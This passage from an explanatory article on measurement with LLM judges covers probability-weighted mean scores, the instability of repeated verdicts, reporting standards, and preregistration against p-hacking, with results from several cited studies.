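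Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two with four judges. They used 2,985 pairs of replies from RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, and 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which the human raters agreed unanimously. The judge had to identify the reply that people preferred, and a tie counted as half right. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench when the judges scored each reply separately.

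| Judge | Mode, with written reasoning | Mean, with written reasoning | Mode, without | Mean, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |

Ties explain most of the gain. Without reasoning, Llama's two modes were equal in 35% of pairs, and in those pairs the mean picked the right reply 69% of the time. Since a tie is scored as 50%, using the mean adds 19 points on those pairs, or almost seven points overall, close to the actual gain of 7.1. Where the modes differed, they were about as accurate as the means.

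Written reasoning reduced the benefit because it narrowed the distribution of scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores on RewardBench was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. But leaving out the reasoning often hurt the smaller judges' performance when they had to name the better of two replies instead of scoring them. Prometheus, for example, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench.

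Wang and colleagues also tested whether to combine the two orders of a pair before or after turning probabilities into verdicts. With reasoning and a tie option, Llama was right 56.7% of the time on RewardBench when they combined verdicts, and 73.1% when they combined probabilities. Position bias had often reversed a verdict even though the combined probabilities still favored the better reply.

They used only one reasoning text per judgment, so their distributions leave out the variation between runs. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, included that variation by sampling five scores for each reply and averaging them. The correlation of GPT-4o's scores with human ratings rose from 0.635 for a single score at temperature zero to 0.666 for the average, and Llama 3.1 70B's rose from 0.593 to 0.641. Taking the most common of GPT-4o's five scores gave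 only 0.647. Without written reasoning, the correlation for GPT-4o's average was almost as high, at 0.664. Researchers can therefore match human ratings more closely by averaging sampled scores, even if a company does not provide token probabilities.

A judge's answers can also contradict each other across formats. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B's separate scores for two replies on a five-point scale conflicted with its direct comparison of them in 23.3% of cases. Using mean scores from a finer scale reduced this to 14.9%. Any method that breaks ties would produce some of this improvement, because equal scores count as a conflict whenever the direct comparison has a winner. Breaking ties at random would resolve half of those conflicts.

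In a later replication, *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested six small judges, including newer ones such as Qwen3.5-9B. In most of the usable runs, mean scores agreed with human ratings better than modes did. Each of five scales, from 1–3 to 1–100, agreed best with human ratings for at least one combination of judge and data set.

The evidence that single scores discard useful information is fairly strong for small judges. It is weaker for the largest current models, because GPT-4o gained less than the smaller judges when they scored without reasoning, and the replication included no large models. Agreement with human ratings shows that the probabilities help to predict which reply people prefer, but not that they are the judge's credences.

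### A stable total with unstable answers

When a measurement is repeated, the total can stay nearly the same even though many of the individual answers change. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' replies to 500 difficult prompts, in both orders and at temperature zero. Rerunning the same setup moved the total score by about one point out of 100, but 21.2% of the prompts changed between a win, a tie and a loss. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes nearly cancelled out.

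The unstable answers were mostly close calls. On prompts where a separate run had shown no preference, 43.4% of the outcomes changed on repetition, compared with about 5% where it had shown a strong one. This instability matters little for judging which of the two models is better overall, but it is a problem for anyone who uses the individual verdicts as training data or to flag unsafe replies.

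More repeatable answers are not necessarily more informative. When Yorke asked for a verdict without reasoning, only 5.6% of the outcomes changed on repetition, but the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% and the total score fell by about four points. A benchmark that drops ties would lose more than twice as many prompts under this format. The shorter prompt also left out several other instructions, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause of these changes.

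### What a report should publish

If a study publishes its item-level probabilities, readers can test its claims themselves. In the honesty example, they could recompute the mean, apply another cutoff or leave out a group of questions. The study should also report the answer shares, separately for each order of the options, because they show what the model does when it has to choose.

If researchers can't release every probability, the most useful summary is the share that falls near the cutoff. In the honesty example, 94% of the pairs have probabilities between 45% and 55% if the claim is an artifact, compared with 6% if it holds. From that share, readers can judge how easily a small lean could have produced the 80%.

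A study should report how many replies were invalid, how many were neutral, and how it handled each kind. For example, in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) repeated a request once if the reply was invalid, dropped the item if the second reply was also invalid, and discarded a model's results if more than half of its replies were invalid. Neutral replies are valid answers, and dropping them turns a question with a tie option back into a forced choice.

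A report should also explain how the researchers extracted each number. Liu and colleagues recommend stating the scale, the extraction rule, and whether mean scores came from token probabilities or from written scores. Extraction mistakes can be hard to notice. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a judge that scored replies from 0 to 100. A standard way to compute its mean score assumes that each number is a single token, but a check before the main experiment showed that the judge wrote each digit as a separate token. The method would have read a score of 85 as 8 and rejected every reply without an error message.

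Finally, researchers can plant a difference of known size to test what the measurement can detect. Thomas and colleagues had models read food diaries and say on which of two days a person had eaten fewer calories. They knew the true calorie counts, so they could select sets of diaries in which the second day was lower in 55%, 60% or up to 95% of cases, and check how often the models' answers revealed the difference. Questions about honesty have no known correct answers, but the pairs with a fraud conviction serve a similar purpose. Weaker evidence, such as a late library book, would test whether the model also responds to smaller differences.

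### Costs and selective reporting

These checks require many more requests than the original honesty study, which needed 1,000. Both orders of the forced choice, the tie option and the stated probability need 6,000, and the 200 planted pairs add 1,200. At one cent per request, the 7,200 requests cost $72, which is little compared with the researcher's time. Access to token probabilities can be a greater obstacle than cost. The commercial service examined in *Auditing the Judge* (2026) returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, which is usually enough for "yes" and "no" but can leave out much of a 100-point scale.

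A more serious objection is that extra formats give researchers more results to choose from. If a study tries eight independent formats and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 34%. Formats that share questions are not independent, so the real figure is usually lower, but still above 5%.

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether language models' estimates shift towards an irrelevant number mentioned beforehand, a bias called anchoring. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis, the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could have selected three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check.

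The way a prompt groups items can be enough to create a finding. Thomas and colleagues asked models which of 100 scientific peer reviews were written by AI. All the reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so presumably AI wrote none of them. With the basic prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none as AI-written when it read them one at a time, but 13 when it read them in batches of ten.

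The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they collect the data. Vaccaro argues that they can register a whole set of formats, together with a rule for combining the results, and then report every one. She also argues that registration matters more when experiments are cheap, because it is easier to search for a desired result. She was responding to some economists' objection that registration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Researchers can still search first and then register the version that gave the result they wanted, so her template also has them report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand.

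Thomas and colleagues go further and propose registering a study for a model that does not exist yet. The researcher finalizes the method using current models, then runs it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They looked for false findings across 20 models and 11 configurations and checked whether each one reappeared in the next model. In the peer review task, 17 of 23 did not reappear, nor did 32 of 44 in the food diary task. The average wait for a new model would have been about two weeks.

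Chance could explain much of the food diary result. A finding there was false if a model chose the second day in at least 53% of 100 pairs when the true figure was about 50%. Random guessing would reach 53 about 31% of the time, so about 69% of such findings would fail to reappear even if no configuration had any effect. The observed figure was 73%. The protocol therefore seems good at removing lucky results, but this test is weaker evidence that it removes distortions many models share. Position bias and the amplification of small leans would probably reappear in the next model, since preregistration doesn't change the forced-choice format.

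The registered plan must therefore include formats that can expose these distortions. For the honesty claim, the researcher could name the mean probability over both orders as the main result and state in advance that a mean below 55% would count against the claim. The researcher would also list the forced choices, the tie option, the stricter cutoffs and the planted pairs in the plan, and commit to publishing all of them whatever the results.
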